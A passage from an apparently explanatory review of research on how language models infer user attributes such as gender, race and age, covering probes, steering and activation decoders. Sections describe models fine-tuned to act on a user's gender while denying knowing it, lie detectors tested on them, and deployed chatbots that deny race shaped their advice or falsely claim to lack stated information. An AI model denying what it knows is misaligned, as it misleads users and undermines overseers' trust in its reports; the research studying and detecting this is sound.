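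Some probe readings are clearly unreliable. After neutral topics, the age probe reads "child" in 100% of cases for Gemma and about 90% for Llama, though the user has said nothing about age. Gemma's 99.8% "child" rate after childish topics is therefore not evidence that the probe detected anything in those topics. Gemma's gender probe has a similar problem. It consistently reads "no information" straight after the introduction, but after six rounds about things like bread and films, it reads "male" in 61% of cases and "female" in 36%.

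The probes were trained on single greetings and may be inaccurate after several long answers from the model, so here too the change in a reading is more informative than its final value. For Gemma, the change is 91 percentage points for "Asian" but only 11 for "male".

Surprisal has its own default labels. "Female" has the lowest surprisal in all of Llama's neutral conversations, and "Black" has the lowest in 94% of OLMo's. The age figures are hard to use. In Gemma's neutral conversations, "child" and "older adult" each have the lowest surprisal 91% of the time, so the two must usually tie.

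"I don't know" is still an accurate reply to "What is my race?", because the user hasn't mentioned race and liking miso soup is weak evidence of it. The templates also don't describe a real user. This part of the experiment can therefore show that stereotypes influence a model even when its direct answers show no sign of it, but it can't show that the model encodes a true fact about the user and doesn't state it when asked.

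### When the user has already stated a group

When the user opens with "Hi, I'm a woman" and then talks about neutral topics, the conversation contains the correct answer to the direct question. The table shows how often, in per cent, the probe and the direct answer matched the stated group after six rounds.

| Stated attribute | Gemma, probe | Gemma, direct | Llama, probe | Llama, direct | OLMo, probe | OLMo, direct |
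|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 86.6 | 55.0 | 99.4 | 90.6 | 66.6 | 24.6 |
| Gender | 94.4 | 14.8 | 94.3 | 60.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Race | 99.8 | 41.4 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 74.5 | 0.7 |
| Socioeconomic status | 99.8 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 92.2 | 6.6 |

The contrast is starkest in Gemma's results for socioeconomic status. When the user says they have a high or low income, the probe identifies it correctly almost every time. When asked directly, Gemma answers correctly in 61% of cases right after the introduction, but never six rounds later. Across the study, most failures to answer correctly are refusals or replies that name no group, and few name the wrong group. If Gemma replies that it has no such information, the transcript is enough to show that the reply is false, because the user has already stated their income.

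Llama answers the same question correctly in 97% of conversations of the same kind, so the silence isn't a general feature of small chatbots. Llama scores lower on gender mostly because the scoring rule discards any answer that names more than one group. Under this rule, it is correct for 95% of women, 87% of men and none of the non-binary users. For non-binary users, it tends to explain that "non-binary" means neither female nor male, so its answer is discarded.

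The difference between the probe's readings and the model's answers is clearest when the topics of a conversation clash with the user's stated group. When women discussed stereotypically male topics with Llama, the probe classified them as male in 38.6% of cases, the highest share of wrong-gender readings for Llama, compared with 0.4% after neutral topics. But when these women asked "What is my gender?", Llama answered correctly 97.6% of the time. When white users discussed stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified them as Asian more often than white, but Llama always answered "white" when asked directly.

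A disagreement between a probe and an answer doesn't by itself show which of them better reflects what the model has inferred. The mismatch between Llama's correct answer and the probe's mistaken reading may arise because the two measurements make the model do different things, which is a simpler explanation than Llama hiding a mistaken belief. A question about gender leads the model to look up the introduction, whereas "I think the gender of this user is" may draw on everything in the conversation. The probe also makes errors, and even after neutral topics it classifies about a quarter of the white users as Asian.

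Gemma reacts to the clash differently, by leaving out the user's race more often rather than naming the wrong one. When Black users discuss neutral topics, 72% of its direct answers give their race correctly. When they discuss stereotypically Hispanic topics, this falls to 18%, but none of the answers identifies them as Hispanic. In its indirect answers about gender, however, stereotypes increase mentions of the stereotyped gender by 8 to 20 percentage points.

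### What steering changed

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the influence of stereotypes by steering. They pushed the activations along the probe's weights, as Chen and colleagues had done, and applied this to ten of the later layers. When they steered towards the group the user had stated, that group's name had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of the conversations, and for many groups it did so in all of them.

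The answers to indirect questions also improved a lot. When men discussed stereotypically female topics with Gemma, the share of indirect answers that mentioned only their stated gender rose from 46% to 81%. But the share of correct direct answers rose only from 7% to 10%. For non-binary users the best result was 39%. If Gemma had failed to answer direct questions because it represented the user's gender too weakly, strengthening that representation should have produced many more direct answers. The result suggests that something else keeps Gemma from answering, such as how it was trained to handle questions about personal attributes.

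Steering towards "no information" was meant to help users who hadn't stated a group, but it largely failed. It lowered surprisal-based readings of the stereotyped group for some attributes, but answers to indirect questions often became more stereotyped. After conversations about Hispanic topics, for example, the share of Llama's answers to indirect questions that named Hispanic people rose from 34% to 42%. The "no information" class consists entirely of greetings without a personal statement, so the steering direction for this class may encode that the user hasn't introduced themselves rather than that there is no basis for a guess.

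When the researchers steered Gemma very strongly towards "male" during a story about a hobby, the text broke down into repetitions of the word "son". "A son" is one of the nine descriptions of men in the probe's training data, so at least part of the steering direction seems to represent the vocabulary of the introductions, and not only the user's gender.

### A model that called almost everyone a child

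In a small 2025 experiment, a researcher asked the model to guess the user's age group instead of stating it as a fact. The researcher took 600 of the role-played age conversations that Chen and colleagues had published and trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B's activations after the words "I think the age of this user is". The best probes were about 95% accurate. The researcher then asked the model which age group it thought the user was in, with the options child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

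The model answered "child" for almost every user, so it scored well on conversations with children and badly on the rest. Moving the instruction to the start of the conversation didn't help. In a second version, the researcher assigned a random six-character code to each age group and asked the model to include the code for the user's group in its output. Accuracy was again low overall and highest for children.

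The researcher interpreted this as a disconnect between representing the user's age and being able to report it. Part of the disconnect may come from how the question was asked. "Child" was the first option in the list, and small models often favour an option because of its position. The scoring added to this by counting the first age group an answer mentioned, so an answer that just repeated the list would have counted as "child". Shuffling the options would show how much of the disconnect remains.

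The probes' accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the wording alone reveals the user's age in these conversations. A commenter on the write-up worried that the topics and the appended phrase leaked the age, and asked for results on a different kind of conversation. The worry about topics is justified, since the probes responded strongly to words like "dinosaurs" and "retirement". The appended phrase can't reveal the age group, because it is the same for every user, but it does prompt the model to work out an age, which the model may not do when the user asks something else.

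Steering provides the best evidence in this experiment. When the researcher pushed the activations towards the user's true age group, the model named the right group more often and also chose the right code more often. The steering directions favour words related to each age, which easily explains the improvement in naming. The codes are random, so favouring those words wouldn't favour the correct code, and the model must have used the altered activations to select it. The improvement shows that the answer can depend on this direction, but because the researcher supplied the true age through the steering, it doesn't show that the model had already inferred the right age and failed to report it.

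### A model trained to hide the user's gender

In all of these experiments, researchers have to infer what the model takes the user to be from the same measurements that are in dispute. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training the model to make an assumption they had chosen. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B (continued its training on a small set of new examples) until it treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. They made a second version that treats every user as a man.

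The training data has three parts. The first is a set of 500 questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender, such as how much iron the user should eat each day. The answer in the female version recommends 18 mg and mentions menstruation, while the answer in the male version recommends 8 mg. No example explicitly states the user's gender, so the model has to infer it from the pattern of the answers.

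The second part contains 225 examples that prevent disclosure. In 150 of them, the user asks what their own gender is and the model declines to determine it. The other 75 are about the assistant's gender. The researchers added them after noticing that the model confused "my gender" with "your gender".

The third part is ordinary chat, ten times as much as the material that teaches the gender. The researchers left it out of an earlier draft, and the model's activation patterns became biased towards the hidden fact. A model trained only on gendered answers may carry traces of gender in all its activations.

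To check that the model had learned the user's gender, they gave it 400 new questions, each with one answer that is right for women and another that is right for men. One question asks which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. The original Gemma scored close to chance. The fine-tuned versions scored about as well as the original did when it was told the user's gender at the start of each question.

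The researchers then tested how well one could recover the gender from the activations. They gave a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, a single exchange in which the user had tried to get the gender out of the fine-tuned model, and asked it to guess "male" or "female". From the text alone, it was right 50% of the time, which is chance. Extra information from the activations helped to different degrees:

- The *logit lens* converts activations from a middle layer into word probabilities, as if they came from the last layer. With the most probable words, the guesser was right 66% of the time.
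- A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, for which researchers have written or generated descriptions. With the descriptions of the most informative features, the guesser was right 87% of the time.

On everyday questions about topics such as posture or sleep, the feature descriptions gave 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50% when the descriptions came from the original Gemma instead, so the signal comes from the fine-tuning and not from the questions.

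These readings come from the first-person pronouns in the user's message, such as "my" in "What is my gender?". The activations at "my" cannot depend on the denial, which comes later in the text. The readings show that the gender is present when the model processes the question, but not that the model uses it while writing the denial. The researchers point out that a model can refuse without using the hidden fact.

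Methods that use only text worked even better, with success rates of 95% to 98%. Broadly, they have the model continue a text that someone else started instead of writing its own reply from the beginning. Small changes in wording had a large effect, with one method's success on a validation set ranging from 45% to 88% across ten phrasings. Measuring surprisal works on a similar principle and also revealed attributes that direct answers left out. At least for these models, the answer to a plain question doesn't reliably show what other text could elicit.

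The experiment shows that a model can act on an attribute and deny knowing it while still encoding it in a form that researchers can read. Such models are useful for testing measurement methods because the experimenter knows the right answer, but they are less informative about ordinary chatbots. The fine-tuned model doesn't infer gender from the conversation, since it treats every user as the same gender. It also learned its denials from training examples, so they don't show why an ordinary model stays silent. Cywiński and colleagues caution that a secret that arises during longer and more complex training may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to find.

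### Later tests of the gender-hiding models

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested a decoder on the same models. They trained it on roughly a million questions about the original Gemma's activations, then applied it to the fine-tuned versions without further training. They asked it which gender was most likely meant and allowed only "male" or "female" as answers. It outperformed all the earlier methods that read activations.

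The question was somewhat familiar to the decoder, because its training had included a task about gender in text. A version trained without that task also reached 91%, but only with the best of several training settings, and the second-best gave 65%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their decoders often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. Someone who didn't already know the planted gender would have trouble telling a correct reading from a wrong one.

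*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compared this decoder with a method that needs no training and looks up similar activations in a stored collection. The decoder was better when the prompt asked directly about the user's attributes, and the retrieval method was better on general questions whose answers depended on gender. Sparse autoencoder features had a recovery rate of 58% on the direct prompts, compared with the 87% that Cywiński and colleagues had obtained. The difference suggests that the recovery rate depends heavily on the procedure, such as which tokens and features the researcher selects. Failing to find an attribute in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there.

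A more basic doubt is whether the fine-tuned models believe what they deny. They could have learned to give advice suited to women and, separately, to refuse questions about gender, without any representation that connects the two habits. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model with two unconnected habits would not be lying. The paper reviews seven families of models trained to hide something and considers the gender-hiding models the strongest case among those with public weights.

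Even these models did less well on new tests. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute gave them tasks unlike those in the training data, in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The female version still assumed a male user 23% of the time. The original check used multiple-choice questions on subjects close to the training examples, so it probably overstated how consistently the model treats users as women.

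The institute's researchers trained new versions from two larger models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. First they instructed each model to treat the user as one gender and deny knowing it. They collected the answers, edited them lightly and trained the model on them without the instruction. When a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the version trained to treat the user as female reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine "allée". When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then does so.

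The reasoning alone doesn't prove a belief, because the training data contained similar reasoning that the model may have learned to imitate. On the new tasks, however, the model based on Qwen 3.5 made the intended assumption in 60% of cases on average, and the one based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. These scores needn't reach 100%, because some of the tasks can be answered well without knowing the user's gender.

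Cooney and colleagues tested general-purpose lie detectors on these models and on others that hide different behaviours. Such a detector, unlike a gender probe, has to recognise a lie whatever it is about. The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, for which chance is 0.5. A probe that reads activations during the answer had a median score of 0.85 when the researchers instructed models to lie, but it scored 0.52 on the models trained to hide something. A second probe, which reads activations when the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

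For the gender-hiding behaviour, the researchers compared training with instruction more closely. When they instructed an ordinary Qwen to hide the user's gender, the follow-up probe still scored 0.85, so its weaker signal after fine-tuning seems to come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the subject of the lie. The other probe did poorly even on the instructed model.

These results are much worse than the recovery rates for gender, but the tasks are very different. Recovering the gender requires knowing in advance that gender is the hidden attribute and choosing between two values. The lie detectors are also tested on control questions about the user's age or hair colour, which the gender-hiding model answers truthfully by saying it doesn't know. A detector has to distinguish these true denials from almost identically worded false ones.

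A model that read the reasoning as well as the answers scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which they acknowledge favours a judge that reads the reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires some way to detect the belief. Test models of this kind therefore leave out beliefs that no available method can detect.

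## Decoders trained to match what the model does, not who the user is

Researchers can check a probe's reading against how the model behaves, instead of against what the model says about the user when asked or the user's actual attributes. Suppose a man chats about clothing design and the model then treats him as a woman. A probe that outputs "female" describes the model correctly, but researchers who score it against the man's actual gender will mark it wrong. Training a probe on users' actual genders causes a similar problem, because the probe can learn to use traces of gender that never affect what the model writes.

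For this reason, Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce trained their decoders to match revealed beliefs. Their November 2025 study covers two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and sets two requirements for a good reading. *Consistency* means that the decoded attribute matches the revealed belief. *Control* means that altering the activations so that the decoder outputs a different attribute also changes the model's behaviour to fit that attribute. The researchers do not claim that a reading that meets both requirements is the model's "true" representation of the user, and they doubt that such a thing is well defined.

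### From follow-up questions to a revealed belief

The training data, called SynthSys, covers 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. Each value has short descriptions of a user, which go into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Each attribute also has questions that the model can't answer well without the value. In one pair, the description mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks, "How many calories should I be eating per day?"

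The model answers each pair twice, and GPT-4.1-mini judges which value each answer assumed, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The order of the options could sway this judge, so the researchers repeat the question in up to ten random orders and record the probability of each choice. The revealed belief in a value a is the average:

p(a) = mean, over answers and orders, of P(judge picks a)

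A pair then has to pass two checks. The value with the highest average must be the one in the description, and its average must be more than 0.01 above the average it gets when the question is asked with no description. The second check accounts for the model's defaults. If "American" averages 0.70 for Llama with no description, then an average of 0.70 for a user described as American doesn't show that Llama used the description, but 0.72 would pass. The margin is very small for averages based on two answers each, so some pairs almost certainly pass by luck.

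About 20% of the pairs passed for the 8B model and 26% for the 70B model. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, rechecked the pairs that passed and wrote questions about the user with matching answers. For the 8B model, this produced roughly 245,000 examples with mixed question formats and as many with only multiple-choice questions.

### What the decoder can see

The decoder receives activations from the user's question but not from the description. The question about calories has the same wording whether the user exercises daily or never, so a word-counting classifier that saw only the question would score close to chance. Any information about exercise in the question's activations must have come from the description through attention. The decoder's accuracy is therefore much harder to explain by wording alone than it was with the role-played conversations. But it doesn't show that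 the model inferred anything, because the description states the attribute and attention may just copy it to the question's tokens.

The defence doesn't apply to the study's other two datasets, SelfDescribe and PRISM. SelfDescribe contains 4,000 synthetic messages in which users hint at their gender, country, occupation or religion, for example by saying that they can't start the day without kimchi jjigae. PRISM contains real conversations. In both, the decoder reads activations from text that contains the clues. Because the decoder is itself a language model, it might recover the word "kimchi" from the activations and infer "South Korea" on its own, whether or not Llama had done so.

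A linear probe can do much less reasoning of its own, but it is hard to know which token to apply it to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) found no fixed token for inferences about the user. The study traced how Llama 3.1 8B fills in the gender line of an imaginary infobox by measuring how much each neuron, a single unit inside a layer, contributed to the word the model wrote. One neuron's contribution separated male users perfectly from the rest. For female users, the best neuron ranked a woman above another user 90% of the time. The study calls its dataset "relatively contrived", and because the researchers forced the model to write a gender, some of these neurons may only help to produce the word.

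If a model can encode an inference about the user at "kimchi" in one message and at "pickled vegetables" in another, a probe that always reads the same positions will sometimes miss it. The probes in the Transluce study read the last five tokens before the model's reply, whereas the decoder read the user's whole message. This gave the decoder more information, both for finding the model's inference and for making its own. A later paper from the same group, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), limits this information by compressing the activations, then trains the decoder to predict the model's behaviour from the compressed version.

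### Results on real conversations

The filters in SynthSys and SelfDescribe keep only cases where the model's revealed belief equals the label, so these datasets can't show which of the two a decoder tracks. PRISM separates them, because its users filled in a survey about themselves and the model often guesses wrong about them.

Measuring revealed beliefs on PRISM was difficult. Many requests, like the one for a story, pushed the model towards one gender whatever the conversation was about. For Llama 3.1 8B, two requests worked, one for a Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for the user's obituary. Choi and colleagues kept a conversation only if both texts gave the user the same gender, right or wrong. They found no usable requests for other attributes, and none for the 70B model. The 70B model's scores on PRISM therefore use the users' actual gender, the target Choi and colleagues argue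 against.

On the 8B model, the decoder matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time and predicted this belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM users' actual genders.

The natural baseline for these scores is the accuracy of always guessing the most common gender. The study doesn't report this baseline or the split between genders. With three possible values (male, female and non-binary), the baseline can't be below 33%, and it would be close to 50% if men and women were about equally common. In that case, the decoder's 61% would be a modest result, and the 56% from asking the model would be only a little better than always guessing the same gender.

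The 73% is harder to judge, because Llama's revealed beliefs can favor one gender even when the users are evenly split. If Llama wrote as though 70% of the users were men, a decoder that always answered "male" would score 70%. SynthSys had a check against such defaults, but the PRISM filter only required the two texts to agree. The comparison with the probe doesn't settle the matter either, because the decoder started as a copy of Llama and may share its defaults, while a probe trained on actual genders wouldn't be expected to. Reporting how often Llama revealed each gender would show how much of the 73% depends on the particular user.

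The infobox and the obituary also make the model write about the user's life, which nearly always requires choosing a gender. A decoder that matches what the model writes there gives good evidence about the gender the model assumes when it has to choose one, but weaker evidence about what it assumes when giving advice on clothes or salaries.

### A score of 6%

On the 70B model, the decoder matched users' actual gender 47% of the time. Asking the model an open-ended question matched it 26% of the time, and asking with a list of options 6%. Always giving the same answer would score about 50% in a sample split evenly between men and women, so the decoder's score is no evidence that it read anything about gender from these conversations. The low scores from asking are more puzzling.

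Refusals could account for much of the 26%, because a reply that declines to guess names no gender and so can't match the user's. Refusals can't account for the 6%, which comes from the multiple-choice version. There, the researchers begin the model's reply with "The answer is" and compare the probabilities of the option letters, so every conversation produces a choice.

Random choices among three options would be right a third of the time, but the model was right only 6% of the time. To score that low by choosing only between male and female in a balanced sample, it would have had to pick the wrong one for almost everybody, which would require a good idea of the right one. It most likely picked "non-binary" for nearly all users, perhaps because that was the closest option to declining. The researchers could check by counting how often it gave each answer letter. If this explanation is right,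 the 6% reflects how the model handles a sensitive question and is almost no evidence of what it can infer.

Direct questions did much better on the 8B model and often worked well, especially when they offered answer options. On country, occupation and religion in SelfDescribe, open-ended questions beat the decoders that had not trained on the test attributes. Gender was the attribute on which asking tended to do worse. Choi and colleagues suggest that the 8B model's training to refuse was incomplete and that gender is more controversial than the other attributes. This explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that decoders generally have better access to the user model, because then they should also have done better on religion and occupation.

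The researchers also suggest that asking might become less reliable as models become more capable. Their evidence is a drop in accuracy between two models of one family, on one attribute in one dataset. A larger model may be better at inferring gender and also more thoroughly trained not to say it, and accuracy alone doesn't separate these effects. The drop matters to someone who wants an answer, whatever its cause. But extending the trend to more capable models in general is a guess until many more models are tested, and the 6% is a poor starting point because it may depend on a single option in the list.

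### Decoders that read well but do not control

To test control, the researchers choose a new value for the attribute and have GPT-5.1 write ten questions with answers that fit it, such as "What country does the assistant think the user lives in?" with the answer "Lebanon". They adjust the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers, then put the adjusted activations back into Llama and look at what it writes. The test uses SelfDescribe, so for gender the behaviour is the word Llama writes in the infobox.

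The effect of steering depended on the decoder. Steering through a version that reads activations from every layer changed the model's behaviour to match the new value in most cases. The decoder's output and the model's behaviour changed together fairly closely for gender, but less closely for other attributes. Another version, which reads only layer 15, near the middle of the model, was about as accurate at reading attributes. During steering, its output changed to the new attribute, but Llama's behaviour mostly still matched the old one.

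One possible reason is that a change at layer 15 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later tokens can still pick up the old attribute from them. But a decoder that reads the keys and values of every layer (the vectors that attention uses to find and move information) failed in the same way, so reading every layer is not enough. A more general reason may be that the steps search for any change that makes the decoder give the desired output, and some of these changes don't affect anything that Llama uses.

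Varying the training data separated reading from control as well:

| Decoder for Llama 3.1 8B | Reading | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, filtered data | Good | Good |
| One middle layer, filtered data | About as good | Poor |
| Keys and values of every layer | About as good | Poor |
| Every layer, unfiltered data | Similar or worse | About as good |
| Every layer, the more general data of the original LatentQA work | Nearly perfect on SelfDescribe, somewhat worse on SynthSys | Worse |

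In the last row, SelfDescribe, the decoder trained on general data read the attributes almost perfectly but was worse at controlling them. High reading accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a decoder has found what drives the model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues don't explain why filtering for consistent beliefs, which is central to the method, improved reading but made almost no difference to control.

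The second test changes the model's activations without using the decoder. The researchers traced which neurons led Llama to write a user's country and picked by hand 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then turned these neurons up while Llama processed the user's message. The more they turned up the France neurons, the more likely Llama was to write "France" in the infobox and the more likely the decoder was to report it. The decoder's training had not included such interventions. This time the version that reads only layer 15 did as well as the one that reads every layer.

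The results of the two tests are compatible. In the first test, the search works on the decoder directly and can exploit its weaknesses. In the neuron test, turning up the neurons changes the model's own computation, and the decoder reads the result. The layer-15 decoder is therefore reasonable for reading an ordinary run but bad for choosing an intervention. But the neuron test covers only three countries, and the researchers chose the neurons because they influenced the infobox, so it can't show that the decoder would detect every change in what the model assumes.

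### Treating forced answers as the belief

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* uses the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user as the training target, and treats them as the model's beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer questions about 13 attributes after each of some 58,000 natural conversations and adversarial prompts. Training compresses the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers, with the goal that a second copy of the model that receives these numbers but not the conversation will give the same answers.

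The models rarely avoided such questions. On average, fewer than 5% of cases per attribute gave no usable letter, and the highest rate was 14.4%, for political orientation on Llama. The questions refer to "this user" and ask what is most likely, which may make them easier to answer than "What gender do you think I am?" The method can't measure a gap between stated and internal beliefs, because it defines the belief as the answer.

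A probe can recognise attributes that users state and still be nearly useless for predicting what a model will say about a user who hasn't stated them. In the study, probes trained on messages with openings like "I don't have much money" scored 0.99 on similar messages sent to Llama, but 0.43 at predicting Llama's multiple-choice answers about natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. (The score is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over classes.) Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 on that task, though they had the advantage of learning from the same kind of answers they had to predict.

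Steering with the compressed vectors changed 78% of Llama's multiple-choice answers to the new value, compared with 21% for the uncompressed activations and 13% for random changes. The training aimed at exactly these answers, which makes the result less surprising. The intervention also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time.

The push also changed behaviour outside the quiz, which is more informative. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% when the researchers pushed its activations from "adversarial user" towards "benign user". Random pushes of the same size and a push from female to male each lowered refusals to 87%, so about 25 percentage points of the fall are specific to intent. The researchers conclude that refusal depends partly on who the model takes the user to be. But conversations with adversarial users also contain many harmful requests,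 so the direction of the push might encode how harmful the request seems rather than anything about the user.

### Putting the activations of larger models into words

All these decoders need training examples for which the researchers already know the right answer. *Natural language autoencoders* avoid this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic for three of the company's models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a single vector of activations into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, has to recover the vector from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery more accurate:

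share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error) / (variation of the activations)

The finished systems recover between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variation. Nobody tells the verbaliser to mention the user, but its descriptions reveal traits such as gender and occupation when a model could infer them from the context. The researchers tested for this and found that scores improved during training. They also point out that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all their tests of this kind. The results therefore show that the descriptions contain information about users, but not that asking the model would have failed to reveal it.

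Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, examined in an audit before the model's release, the decoder's descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

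The researchers used the descriptions to trace the cause to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. This is good evidence that the verbaliser picked up something that affected the model's behaviour. It is less clear whether that was a belief about the user, because data of this kind teaches a model to predict the language of the reply. A representation meaning "this reply will be in Russian" could produce many of the same mentions of Russian as one meaning "this user is Russian".

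Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also explain why one shouldn't simply ask the model a follow-up question. Their example is asking whether a model suspects it is being tested, but the reasons apply equally to questions about users. A follow-up question lets the model go back over the whole conversation and draw new conclusions. It also relies on the model answering honestly. A verbaliser receives only one vector, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions, although the researchers concede that it could still infer more than the vector encodes. By the same reasoning, there is more reason to suspect a decoder of adding its own inferences if it reads every token of a user's message.

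The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text. Broad themes are right more often than details, and a claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true. With decoders that answer questions, the question itself also hints at an answer. When the Anthropic researchers trained some of these, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. An omission is hard to interpret because a concept may be present in the activations even if the decoder can't put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction and documents blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned decoders. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends question-answering decoders mainly for complex, open-ended questions, but choosing between two or three genders is a simple, closed question.

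The clearest comparison between verbalising a model's activations and asking the model directly is about people who wrote documents, not chatbot users. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B to name a blogger's age group, a book's period and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document.

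They conclude that Qwen's activations contain knowledge that Qwen can't report when asked. The verbaliser's training may explain part of its advantage, because it began with examples written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might have taught it to notice such traits. Reluctance is unlikely to explain Qwen's worse answers, since guessing the century of a book is hardly sensitive. A small model can apparently fail to use information it encodes, even on harmless questions.

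The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Asking became more reliable with capability on these tasks, but less reliable for gender on the two Llama models. Both results can hold if more capable models are better at working out who wrote a text and also more reluctant to tell users about themselves. Asking one large model about the same message twice, once as an unnamed author's and once as the user's own, would help separate the two effects.

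Opus was much less accurate on age than on period or native language, and improvements to the verbaliser that helped on most other tests did not help on age. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that Qwen's activations contain little information about a blogger's age.

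## What deployed models say and do

Outside researchers can't probe or steer GPT-5, Gemini or Claude because the companies that make these models don't release the weights, which are needed to record activations. Researchers at Anthropic could decode the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 because their company built it. Everyone else has to work from text, comparing what a model says about the user with the assumptions about the user in its other answers.

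This comparison can show that a chatbot's advice changes with clues about the user and that its answers about the user don't mention this. It does not establish whether the clues changed the advice by leading the chatbot to infer something about the user.

### Recommendations that follow race, and denials that race mattered

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared advice with self-report in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The requests came from made-up American users choosing a university, or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others only mentioned things, or wrote in a dialect, associated with a racial group. A baseline group gave no clue to their race. Each model answered about 8,600 requests per task.

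The researchers looked up every recommended place in US government statistics and averaged the share of people there who belonged to the user's group:

mean share = average over recommendations of (people of the group in the place / all people in the place)

Stating a race had the largest effect. Mentioning things associated with a race also consistently raised the share, while dialect made little or no difference. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, because the models' default recommendations already resembled those they gave white users.

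After the models made their recommendations, the researchers asked them, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When Black, Hispanic or Asian users had stated their race, the models usually said yes. When the users had given only indirect clues, the models said yes at most 7.7% of the time. The table shows the mean share of the user's group, in per cent, for some of the models.

| Model, user and task | No clue given | Model denied that race mattered | Model agreed that it did |
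|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Black, neighbourhoods | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Black, neighbourhoods | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o, Hispanic, neighbourhoods | 35.2 | 38.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Hispanic, universities | 5.8 | 10.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, Black, universities | 11.2 | 11.2 | 29.2 |

If all the denials were correct, the middle column should match the baseline, the column for users who gave no clue. It is higher in most rows, so some denials were probably false. But it is much closer to the baseline than to the last column, and for GPT-4o mini it equals the baseline. The models therefore tended to admit the influence where it was strongest. The averages can't show which denials were false, because a rise of five points could come from a small change in every list or a large change in a few.

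Some denials may be literally true even where the clue changed the advice. In one example, a student mentions volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, and the chatbot recommends historically Black universities. The volunteering could have prompted that recommendation without any inference about the student's race. "Your race played no part, but your volunteering did" would then be accurate and more useful than a bare denial.

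Kantharuban and colleagues chose the clues by asking each model to list things it associated with each group, then removed items that appeared on several groups' lists. The models could therefore name these associations when asked about the groups in general. This makes it less likely that the denials occurred because the models hadn't learned the stereotypes, but it doesn't show that a model applied a stereotype to the user.

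The follow-up question is also harder than "What is my race?", which a model can answer with just a guess about the user. To say whether race influenced a list of universities, the model has to identify the cause of its own earlier answer, and it may have no reliable way to do that. The 7.7% figure is therefore better evidence that models explain their advice poorly than that they conceal what they have inferred about a user.

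### GPT-5's career advice

A year later, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested career advice from GPT-5 alongside their probes of open models. For each of 200 pairs of jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, they asked the model five times which job suited the user. In one version, the user stated a gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?" GPT-5 refused more than 98% of these requests and asked for more context.

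In the other version, the user didn't mention gender, but the system prompt contained a remembered fact about which sport the user does. This imitates the memory of products like ChatGPT, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. This time, GPT-5 answered. According to the study's main text, it recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men and 62.5% when it was associated with women.

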